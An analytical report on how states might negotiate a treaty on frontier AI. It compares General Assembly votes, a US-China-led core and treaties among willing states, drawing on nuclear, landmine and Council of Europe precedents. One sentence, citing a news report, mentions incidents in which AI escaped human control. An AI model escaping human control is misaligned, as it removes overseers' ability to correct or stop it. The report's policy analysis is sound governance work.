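| October 2026 (committee) | Autonomous weapons | 163 to 5 |
| November 2026 (committee) | AI governance and development | 79 to 57 |

Resolution 79/325, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, comes closest to a framework for frontier AI. It set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) allows the panel one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can therefore describe the risks of a large training run but cannot recommend a cap.

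The Dialogue has even less authority. It meets once a year for up to two days so that governments, companies and others can share experience, and two Co-Chairs draft a summary. IISD, which reports on UN meetings, described its launch in September 2025 as an opportunity for participants to share their expectations. The first full session took place in Geneva in July 2026, back to back with a UN telecommunications summit on AI. The second will be in New York in 2027, and its Co-Chairs must also consult governments and "agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. During that review, at the session that begins in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to renew the terms of the panel and the Dialogue. The review would be a natural occasion to propose a negotiating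 mandate, though the resolution does not provide for one.

The limits tightened while states were drafting the resolution. A June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), used "non-military domain" only to describe the Compact. A July version excluded military AI from the resolution itself and from all activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept that wording. The exclusion could be awkward for a treaty on frontier AI, because an army and a bank can use the same general-purpose model.

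States could have voted on a stronger text but chose to adopt this one without a vote, and it has the caution of a consensus document. Even so, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States cast one of the two votes against.

Resolution 80/58 of December 2025, on military AI, arranged informal exchanges among states but did not start negotiations. According to a UN release, a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems passed at the same session despite opposition from France, Israel and Russia, among others.

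Autonomous weapons have drawn the largest majorities. Human Rights Watch welcomed the December 2024 resolution because it created a new UN forum to discuss them. A year later, 156 states backed another text in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and the plenary vote was 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Stop Killer Robots explained that this text took note of the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty but only asked the CCW's experts to complete their elements of an instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the committee's October 2026 vote on a further draft. The plenary usually takes up the First Committee's drafts in early December, but it does not appear to have voted on this draft by 5 December.

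The supporters of a treaty on these weapons could probably have opened talks in the Assembly. The 98 states that backed a binding instrument in November were about half of the UN's membership, and abstentions would have reduced the number of votes they needed. They went to the CCW instead. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the talks there as ending in a watered-down agreement. Many of the supporters presumably wanted Russia and the United States to take part, and so took the main argument against voting seriously.

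The vote on 25 November 2026 was much closer. Russia had introduced the draft on AI governance, and EconoTimes lists Canada, Japan, Norway and Switzerland among the states opposed. The reported total of 47 abstentions may be wrong, since Век's *Российская резолюция об искусственном интеллекте одобрена во Втором комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives 42, but abstentions did not affect the outcome. Not all 57 opponents were against a UN role in AI. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and the EU complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before governments had discussed the substance. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part in the second Dialogue.

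Only nine months earlier, two states had voted against the panel's members. A mandate for frontier AI would probably do better if a broad group of governments sponsored it and settled the arguments about overlapping UN processes beforehand. Brazil would be an obvious candidate to lead. It proposed the voting clause for the cybercrime talks, and at the Assembly in September President Lula called a failure to regulate AI and the big technology companies an "unforgivable historical omission".

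### The American objection

Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's president, counted 128 delegations that raised AI at that September meeting, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributes the alarm about AI to warnings by company insiders and incidents in which AI had escaped human control.

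In his last address to the Assembly, Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to regulate AI (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*). He proposed a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight. *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) reports that he called the power that comes from data, computing capacity and algorithms "highly-concentrated" and said it was advancing faster than people can understand its consequences. It is unclear from the reports whether his framework would be binding. A Secretary-General can propose negotiations but cannot open them, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

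President Trump rejected international control of AI at the same meeting, calling it a "globalist scheme". Xinhua reported that he promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", while watching it closely. The United States therefore seems very likely to vote against a treaty mandate, but its vote alone would not be enough to defeat one.

Critics of the voting route say its central weakness is that it can produce an agreement without the states that matter most. The Assembly could adopt a cap on training compute by 191 votes to 2, but if the two were the United States and China, the cap would leave out the states where companies build the most capable systems. Russia was using this argument in 2023 to try to keep talks on autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), according to a UN summary in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report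 2023* (2023). The nuclear-armed states stayed out of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which other governments negotiated under an Assembly mandate.

Supporters reply that a treaty can affect states that have not joined it. Its members can write its standards into their own laws and require foreign developers to meet them before selling AI services in their markets. Its text would also give legislators and campaigners in Washington or Beijing something specific to demand. A government that refused at first might join later, after an election or a serious accident. A negotiation that began in 2027 and took as long as the one on cybercrime would finish in 2032. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a different American administration would decide whether to sign.

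The Arms Trade Treaty gives this reply some support. Of three large arms exporters, only China has joined, and it did so in 2020, seven years after abstaining in the Assembly vote that adopted the treaty. Russia also abstained and has not joined. The United States signed but never ratified, and in 2019 it told the UN that it did not intend to become a party. An arms treaty can still do some good if an exporter joins seven years late, but a training cap would have to bind the leading developers before they built the systems it was meant to prevent. A delay of that length could easily make the cap useless.

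## The case for starting with the leading AI powers

A majority in the General Assembly can open talks on frontier AI over American and Chinese objections, but it cannot make either government accept the result. Under the third procedure, the states that build the most capable systems agree first, and other governments join later. Supporters accept that most of the world would miss the first round, because they expect that the United States and China, whose signatures matter most, would not sign a universal text.

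### The argument from small numbers

Moisés Naím, then editor of *Foreign Policy*, gave the idea its best-known form in a 2009 essay on "minilateralism". He proposed inviting the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a given problem. By his count, a climate deal needed about 20 countries, which together produced about 75 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, and a deal on nuclear proliferation needed 21.

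Part of the case for starting with the leading AI powers is that a smaller group has fewer relationships to manage and fewer potential vetoes. Two states have one bilateral relationship, 20 states have 190, and the UN's 193 members have 18,528. If each state independently had a 5 per cent chance of refusing a given text, two states would adopt it by consensus 90 per cent of the time, 20 states 36 per cent of the time, and the 128 parties to the CCW about once in 700 attempts. In practice, governments follow their allies and delegates rewrite a text that meets resistance, so the chance of adoption falls less steeply as more states join.

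In *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011), the political scientist David Victor argued that large emitters should form a club and exchange conditional offers, with each government stating what more it would do if the others did more too. Members could keep some of the benefits for themselves, which would give outsiders a reason to apply. Victor's model was trade, where the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began with 23 governments in 1947 and its successor, the World Trade Organization, has 166 members.

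For frontier AI, Naím's number could be as low as two. Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found about 75 per cent of the computing performance in their dataset in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though they covered only a fraction of the world's AI clusters. The two countries could cap their own companies' training runs on their own, but a broader agreement would need more members. To control the supply of chips as well, they would need Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and the Netherlands, where ASML builds the machines that print them.

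### Who belongs in the core

Scher and colleagues make the fullest case for a coalition led by the United States and China. They reason that companies in these two countries do most frontier development, so no deal can work without accommodating both governments' strategic interests. They don't think two states are enough, because the next most capable country would eventually catch up, so the coalition would admit as many others as possible after the two countries start it.

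They expect other states to join as governments learn more about the risks, and because members would receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States with particular leverage over AI development could also gain seats on the executive council. If some states still refused, the coalition could go beyond sanctions and disrupt their AI projects. This assumes that both leading governments are already very worried about superintelligence. If Washington and Beijing were only mildly worried, they would have the same influence but much less reason to use it to persuade countries such as India or the United Arab Emirates.

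If negotiators want more than two states in the core, it would make more sense to pick them for their chips, data centres and laboratories than to combine NATO's 32 members with China. The NATO option would bring in Britain and France, which have AI companies of their own, and the Netherlands. But it would leave out Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, which matter to the chip supply, while giving seats to Iceland and Montenegro, which do not. A bigger problem is that China would lose any vote that split along alliance lines, so it would presumably insist on consensus, which would give all 33 states a veto. Any group picked for its AI resources would still have to find a role for Taiwan that Beijing could tolerate.

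*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers first reach an agreement without either superpower, then use trade pressure to bring both in. That pressure would increase as more members joined. No government appears to have proposed opening negotiations on binding frontier limits in this way.

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks an attempt by middle powers to start without the United States and China would fail. He argues that middle-power governments know and care less about AI than the two governments they would want to constrain, and that Washington and Beijing might see the effort as a ploy to catch up. His example is Britain's attempt to establish a permanent series of AI safety summits. Other participants brought their own priorities, and France eventually dropped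 the focus on safety. But Britain had invited both the United States and China to the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, so it was not trying to start without them.

Leicht may underrate the leverage of countries such as the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government licenses their export. But the machines contain American components, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence, so it would probably need many partners before it risked a confrontation.

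### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI on and off since a single official session in Geneva in May 2024. They returned to the subject in September 2026, before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the discussion as part of trade consultations. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

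After the visit, each government published its own account. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives Beijing's, which lists AI seventh of eight items. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions side by side.

| | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
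| Task | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but Beijing continued to call it AI. Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

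Officials then described different purposes for the bilateral talks. The United States was treating them as a substitute for multilateral rules, while China, at least in public, was treating them as a contribution to those rules. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun mentioned the dialogue alongside a fair global system of AI governance centred on the UN, according to Xinhua's Japanese service.

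Nobody would give a date for the November exchange. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, the Foreign Ministry referred the question to the responsible department, which was not named in the report by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due, and no official had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

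Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, and Trump named super intelligence among several areas for cooperation. The account does not mention a session of the dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the two had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed the definition.

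The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends a principle that Xi and President Biden stated for nuclear weapons in 2024. Udinmwen noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), that neither side had explained how it would work.

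The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, but by 5 December neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, a list of incidents or a working channel. The governments may count the Shenzhen conversation as the promised exchange. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Even if the dialogue keeps to its schedule, officials would still have no mandate to negotiate an agreement. Washington and Beijing have told them to exchange views but not to draft anything, and have set no scope for an agreement, no deadline and no rule for adopting one. Trump and Xi would have to make a further decision to turn the dialogue into a negotiation, and Trump said on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that he opposed strong regulation of AI.

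### Two treaties that a few states drafted

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union chose to negotiate a nuclear test ban among themselves. President Kennedy announced in June that the talks would be held in Moscow. The three delegations met on 15 July and initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty ten days later. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. More than 120 states have joined it.

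Only the three governments took part in the Moscow talks, and they wrote the amendment clause to keep control of the treaty afterwards. A majority of the parties, including all three original ones, must approve any amendment. In the late 1980s, a group led by Mexico, Indonesia and four other states proposed extending the ban to underground tests and gathered the support of a third of the parties, enough to force an amendment conference. The conference met in New York in January 1991. The United States and Britain opposed the amendment, so it could not pass, and the parties instead voted 74 to 2 to continue consultations.

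Other states had more influence over the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they saw the text while it was still a draft. The General Assembly had asked in 1965 for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and an 18-nation committee in Geneva took up the task. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the committee and controlled the drafting. In August 1967 they presented identical texts, with the article on inspections left blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

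States without nuclear weapons then won several changes. The August draft had mentioned disarmament only in its preamble, and they secured an article that obliges every party to negotiate towards it in good faith. They also won stronger promises of peaceful nuclear technology, regular review conferences, and an initial term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one. The Assembly debated the text again in the spring of 1968, obtained a few more changes and endorsed it by 95 votes to 4. The treaty now has about 190 parties.

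The Non-Proliferation Treaty is even harder to amend than the test ban, since every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty must agree, and it has never been amended. Its expiry date was more useful to the other parties. In 1995 the nuclear powers needed a majority to extend the treaty, and the others got stronger reviews and a resolution on the Middle East in return for extending it indefinitely. States that join a frontier AI treaty late would probably get more from a scheduled renewal than from a right to propose amendments.

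Both precedents make the procedure look somewhat easier than it would be for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required the superpowers to give up very little, since it let them keep their weapons, whereas a training cap would first restrict the states that drafted it. The test ban did restrict its drafters, but only after they had excluded underground tests because they could not agree on how to inspect for them. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside each other's territory. A training run inside a data centre leaves no fallout, so Washington and Beijing would have to start by settling the kind of inspection question that the Moscow negotiators set aside.

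### Vetoes, outsiders and distrust

Starting with a small group does not produce a more ambitious agreement if the most reluctant state is in it. Two states that can each veto an agreement still decide by consensus, so Underdal's law applies to them as it does to 128 states. In the earlier example of five states negotiating a cap on training compute, suppose the leading powers are the two whose strictest acceptable caps are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The strictest cap they can both accept is 10^26, the same cap all five would have reached by consensus.

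Supporters can concede this and still prefer two vetoes to 128. The procedure removes everyone else's veto without giving the two any new power, since either could already wreck a training cap by staying out of it. Two leaders can also trade chip exports for a training cap, because no mandate confines them to one subject.

They have shown little sign of doing so. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, apparently without asking for anything on AI safety in return. AsiaOne also reported that Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own chips. If that continues, looser chip restrictions, the concession Washington could most easily offer, will be worth less to China.

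States excluded from the negotiations may reject the resulting agreement, and China has already objected to exclusive groups it does not belong to. On 16 November, after reports that the United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration on AI, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that nobody should form closed and exclusive "small circles" in the field, according to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. India or Brazil could make the same objection to an agreement between the United States and China.

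The nuclear precedents suggest that states care more about what a treaty requires of them than about who wrote it. India sat on the 18-nation committee but has always refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on the ground that it divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. Most of the states that did join had no seat on the committee. But the committee let some states without nuclear weapons ask for concessions, and the articles they won on disarmament and technology gave later members a reason to join. Other states would be much less likely to accept a finished US–China text that required inspectors in every large data centre and gave them nothing in return. The United States and China could reduce this risk by showing other states the draft before finalising it.

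Distrust is the more immediate obstacle, since it may prevent the first meeting. In Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen suggests that the two governments may prefer to build trust on easier subjects such as farm trade. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to strain the relationship. The relationship also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term ends in January 2029.

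Rivals have nevertheless made arms control agreements in worse conditions. The Moscow talks opened nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, which had brought the two sides close to nuclear war. Scher and colleagues assume that trust will be low, so their design supports each power's own efforts to check on the other. Leicht replies that researchers have made progress on the technical side of verification but not on the politics. Inspectors would need access to models and training processes that both governments increasingly guard as strategic assets. An incident channel avoids most of this difficulty because each side decides what to report, but this also means it gives little assurance that the other side is showing restraint.

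### Whether agreement can come before a crisis

More broadly, Leicht argues that all such efforts are premature, whoever starts them. He distinguishes agreements made before powerful AI arrives from those made in reaction to it, and thinks meaningful agreements of the first kind are nearly impossible. His models for the second kind are the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty and the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme. By his account, the naval powers kept racing for years after the First World War and signed the treaty only once Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. The Iran deal was a narrow response to one danger from one state, reached long after everyone understood what nuclear weapons could do.

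He expects AI to follow this pattern for several reasons. The United States can regulate its own companies and wants little from other countries on AI. Governments disagree about how important the technology is. Their views will also keep changing during any long negotiation, and each time, senior politicians will reopen bargains that junior officials struck for other purposes. The EU's AI Act nearly failed in this way when AI became politically important halfway through the drafting.

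Leicht anticipated some of the 2026 dialogue in an essay that seems to predate it. He expected the United States to avoid international dealings on AI beyond hard bilateral bargaining, and an undefined incident channel agreed during trade talks is close to that. But the two governments did create the channel before an emergency required it, which is a modest form of preparation.

The historical record is more mixed than his examples suggest. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States and the Soviet Union largely settled between themselves, banned nuclear weapons from orbit before anyone had stationed one there. Neither power much wanted to, so the ban required little sacrifice, whereas a cap on frontier training would require a great deal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty can support either side of the argument. It was preventive for the many states that had no nuclear weapons, but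 its negotiators had more than twenty years' experience of the danger.

The two camps also disagree about the risks of waiting. Scher and colleagues warn that verification will become harder as AI hardware spreads and the chip supply chain loses its bottlenecks. A crisis in 2030 might create the political will for an agreement only after inspectors can no longer find the chips. Leicht accepts that governments that wait until they understand AI clearly may act too late. He therefore wants experts to prepare short, modular proposals that leaders could adopt at an emergency summit, even one provision at a time.

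The test ban came about in much this way. Britain and the United States presented a draft of a limited ban in Geneva in August 1962, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The missile crisis followed in October. When the three governments met in Moscow the next summer, they needed only ten days to reach agreement, partly because they could work from that draft.

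## The case for a treaty among willing states that others can join

States that want rules on frontier AI could also write a treaty among themselves, without waiting for a majority in the General Assembly or a decision in Washington and Beijing. The participants in this fourth procedure are the states that already accept the treaty's aim, whatever their capability.

The process usually begins when a few governments announce an aim, such as a ban on a weapon, and invite every state that shares it. To participate, a government endorses a short declaration. Governments that refuse may attend as observers but cannot formally object. The participants negotiate the details, adopt a text by agreement or by vote, and open it for signature. States that stayed away can accede later on the terms the treaty sets.

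Requiring governments to endorse a declaration before joining the talks keeps out only open opponents. A government could endorse it to get a seat and then object to every draft, so the participants still need a way to decide by vote when consensus fails.

### How the landmine ban left the consensus forum

The best-known example is the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. In May 1996 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol that restricted these mines but did not ban them. Several dozen governments wanted a ban but could not get one by consensus, so Canada invited them to a meeting in Ottawa that October. Fifty states that endorsed the meeting's declaration took part, and 24 others came as observers. On the last day Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, surprised them by inviting them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty they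 had not yet negotiated.

Austria wrote a draft treaty, which governments discussed in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels during the first half of 1997. In Brussels, 97 of them signed a declaration supporting a complete ban on using, making, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines. Governments had to endorse the declaration to get a full seat at the final negotiations in Oslo that September. About 90 states took part, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote if they could not reach consensus.

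The United States had wanted to hold the talks in the Conference on Disarmament, where it would have had a veto, and joined the process only weeks before Oslo. It asked for an exception for mines in Korea, another for mines packaged with anti-tank weapons, and a right to withdraw in wartime. It also proposed that the treaty take effect only after 60 states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, had ratified it, or else that states be allowed to delay some obligations for nine years. The other participants refused. The United States gave up its proposals, and the conference adopted the text on 18 September without needing a vote.

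In December 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, 29 months after Axworthy's invitation.

### What the major powers outside it did

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Its roughly 160 parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and supporters argue that the treaty also changed the behaviour of some outsiders. China cut its stockpile from an estimated 110 million mines to fewer than five million, by its own account. The United States has laid almost none since the 1991 Gulf War and has given more money for mine clearance than any other country. Legal trade in the mines has nearly disappeared.

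Some of this restraint came before the treaty, since the United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992. The restraint has also been easy to reverse. The Trump administration loosened American limits in 2020. The Biden administration tightened them again in 2022 but approved sending mines to Ukraine in November 2024. India and Pakistan mined their border during the crisis of 2001–02, and Russia has laid mines on a very large scale in Ukraine since 2022.

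In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, citing the Russian threat. The treaty requires six months' notice and does not release a state that is at war when the notice period ends, so they had to decide while they were still at peace.

A landmine ban does some good even without Russia, because each member that stops laying mines spares the people those mines would have killed or injured. States that agreed to cap AI training could not count on a similar benefit if a powerful developer stayed outside the agreement.

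### Autonomous weapons after November 2026

Campaigners have hoped for years that states would negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, as they did for landmines. When the CCW's conference weakened the proposed mandate in November, Løvold concluded that states serious about rules would now have to pursue them "elsewhere", but did not name a government or forum that might take up the work. Possible forums include the General Assembly and a separate conference.

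The obvious core of a separate process would be the dozen or so states that had backed the plan to finish a protocol within a year. They include Austria, which drafted the landmine treaty, and Ireland, which hosted the 2008 conference that adopted a ban on cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporters of a binding instrument, nearly twice as many as took part in the 1996 Ottawa conference.

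These governments may still prefer to wait to see what the CCW's experts write when they meet in March 2027. They would also be asking for a harder sacrifice than Axworthy did. By 1996 many officers considered anti-personnel mines an old weapon their armies could do without, whereas armies are now investing heavily in autonomous weapons.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The nearest precedent in AI is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Committee of Ministers set the aim in advance by asking for a convention based on the Council's standards. It also invited interested non-European states that shared the Council's values and aims. An explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024) lists eleven that took part as observers: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel,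 Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. China, India and Russia did not take part.

Only the Council's members could vote, but the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews with participants. The Commission negotiated for the EU's member states and deliberately slowed the work until they gave it a mandate in November 2022, so serious negotiation began only in the spring of 2023.

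The main dispute was over private companies. The Commission wanted the obligations to cover them by default, while letting each state exempt them. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted to leave companies out unless a state chose to include them, and made clear that it could not sign otherwise. The final text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), largely follows the American position. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address" the risks and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles or by "other appropriate measures". This meant the United States could sign without openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

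Europeans were responsible for another large gap, on national security. EU governments had kept it out of their own AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the convention. The American negotiators wanted to cover it so that, according to Hoxtell, governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The Americans eventually gave way, and the convention lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests.

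The convention also excludes national defence entirely. It excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train the world's most capable model and keep it in-house largely outside the convention, even in a country that applied every principle to private companies. A treaty on frontier AI would have to start by covering research and development before release.

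By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, according to Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. They are the EU, 15 of the Council's member states, and five of the eleven non-members that helped to write it: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and is the only signatory to have done so.

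The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states, and the EU is not a member state. No further ratification appears to have followed by early December. Even if four more signatories ratified before the end of the month, the convention would not bind anyone until April 2027, because at least three months must pass before it takes effect.

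Hoxtell thinks it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under President Trump. The negotiators weakened the text for a government that may never be bound by it, but Britain, Canada and Japan wanted the same concession and may still ratify. The concession has done little damage so far among the three signatories that have filed declarations. The EU and Norway chose to apply the principles to private companies, and Ukraine chose other measures. The four governments that asked for this choice have not yet said how they will use it.

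States that did not help write the AI convention may find it harder to join than Hoxtell's description of it as "universally open" suggests. Under Article 31, they can join only once it is in force and only by invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the parties. If Andorra were a party, for example, it could keep out India. The landmine treaty, by contrast, lets any state accede. The states that negotiated the AI convention avoided a Russian or Chinese veto over the text, but amendments need acceptance by every party, so any party can block them.

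### How an entry-into-force clause can restore the veto

Drafters can also give a veto to states that never attended the talks, by making the treaty's entry into force depend on their ratification. The landmine treaty avoided this by requiring 40 ratifications from any states, so no single refusal could stop it. If the Oslo conference had accepted the American formula, China, Russia and the United States could each have kept the treaty from taking effect, and it would still not be in force.

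The nuclear test-ban treaty contains the kind of clause that Oslo rejected. It can enter into force only after 44 named states ratify it, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the Conference on Disarmament's work in 1996. India, which was listed over its own objection, blocked the text in the conference that August. Australia got around this by taking the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3. India has never signed, and the treaty cannot enter into force until it ratifies.

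Nearly 180 states have ratified the test ban. Nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires are not among them: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. If the test ban had required ratification by any 40 states, as the landmine treaty did, it would have taken effect in January 2000.

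The drafters included the list because Britain, China and Russia did not want to give up testing while India, Israel and Pakistan remained free to test. Governments negotiating limits on frontier AI would have the same worry about rivals, but they might require a minimum share of computing power instead of naming countries.

Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, hold 60, 20, 12 and 8 per cent of the world's frontier computing power, and the treaty takes effect once the states that ratify it together hold a set share. A state can block the treaty on its own if the other three together hold less than that share.

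| Share the ratifying states must hold | States that can block alone | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | None | B, C and D hold 40 per cent without A |
| 55 per cent | A | Without A, the others hold 40 |
| 85 per cent | A and B | Without B, the others hold 80 |
| 90 per cent | A, B and C | Without C, the others hold 88 |
| 95 per cent | All four | Without D, the others hold 92 |

A higher threshold gives members more assurance that their main competitors are bound, but it also lets more states block the treaty. At 85 per cent, even small states like C and D could block it together, because A and B hold only 80 per cent.

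If the threshold were based only on shares and set as low as 55 per cent, A could bring the treaty into force by ratifying alone, and would be its only party. Drafters can prevent this by also requiring a minimum number of ratifications. If they required three, however, any two of B, C and D could block the treaty by refusing to ratify.

Shares of computing power also change while governments are deciding whether to ratify. If C built data centres until it held 16 per cent and A's share fell to 56, the 85 per cent rule would give C a veto it did not have when the states adopted the text. C would therefore have a reason to build before ratifying. To prevent this, drafters could fix each state's share in an annex on the day of adoption, though the figures would soon be out of date.

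Pilz and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent. On those figures, any threshold above 25 per cent in such a clause would give the United States a veto, while China would have one only above 85 per cent. China would hardly accept a clause that gave only its rival a veto, so the two might settle on 86 per cent, which would give one to each of them and to nobody else. But the willing states would then have to wait for Washington and Beijing, which they had set out to avoid.

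A treaty can set strict terms for its entry into force without making every state wait until they are met. The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone set such terms but allowed any signatory to waive them for itself. Most did, and the treaty bound them years before the last states in the region joined. An AI treaty could include the same kind of waiver, so that cautious governments could wait for their rivals to join while others started at once.

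### What supporters promise, and who actually joins

Supporters expect a treaty among willing states to be quick because no participant disputes the aim. Governments produced the landmine text within a year of Axworthy's invitation, and the AI convention took about a year of serious negotiation, while the cybercrime talks in the General Assembly took five years. But ratification can use up the time saved. The AI convention is still not in force more than 30 months after its adoption, whereas the landmine treaty became binding less than 18 months after it was adopted in Oslo.

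Whether a treaty among willing states sets a clear standard depends on how the participants respond when an important state asks for exceptions. The negotiators in Oslo refused, and the United States did not join. The negotiators of the AI convention agreed and got an American signature, but this loosened the text for the other parties too. Many EU governments had decided early on that wide participation mattered more than an ambitious treaty.

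Willing states could leave some details until later. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examine framework conventions, which set general duties first and add specific ones through later protocols. They warn that such a convention on AI could be ineffective, as many earlier ones have been. They propose combining a wide scope with firm obligations on the issues where states already agree. For frontier AI, those obligations might include reporting serious incidents or testing models before release.

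But a treaty that starts where states already agree will cover what they are least likely to need to change. In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that many treaties have good compliance records because they are shallow. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty among willing states is especially open to this criticism because its members are self-selected.

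The AI convention fits the description closely. The Council of Europe's explanatory report states that no provision is intended to create new human rights obligations. Many of the convention's duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a party may meet them with laws it already has. Hoxtell found that EU officials knew throughout that compliance with the AI Act would satisfy the convention. In its declaration on private companies, the EU names the act as its means of applying the convention's principles. The EU, the only party to have ratified, may therefore have the least left to do to comply.

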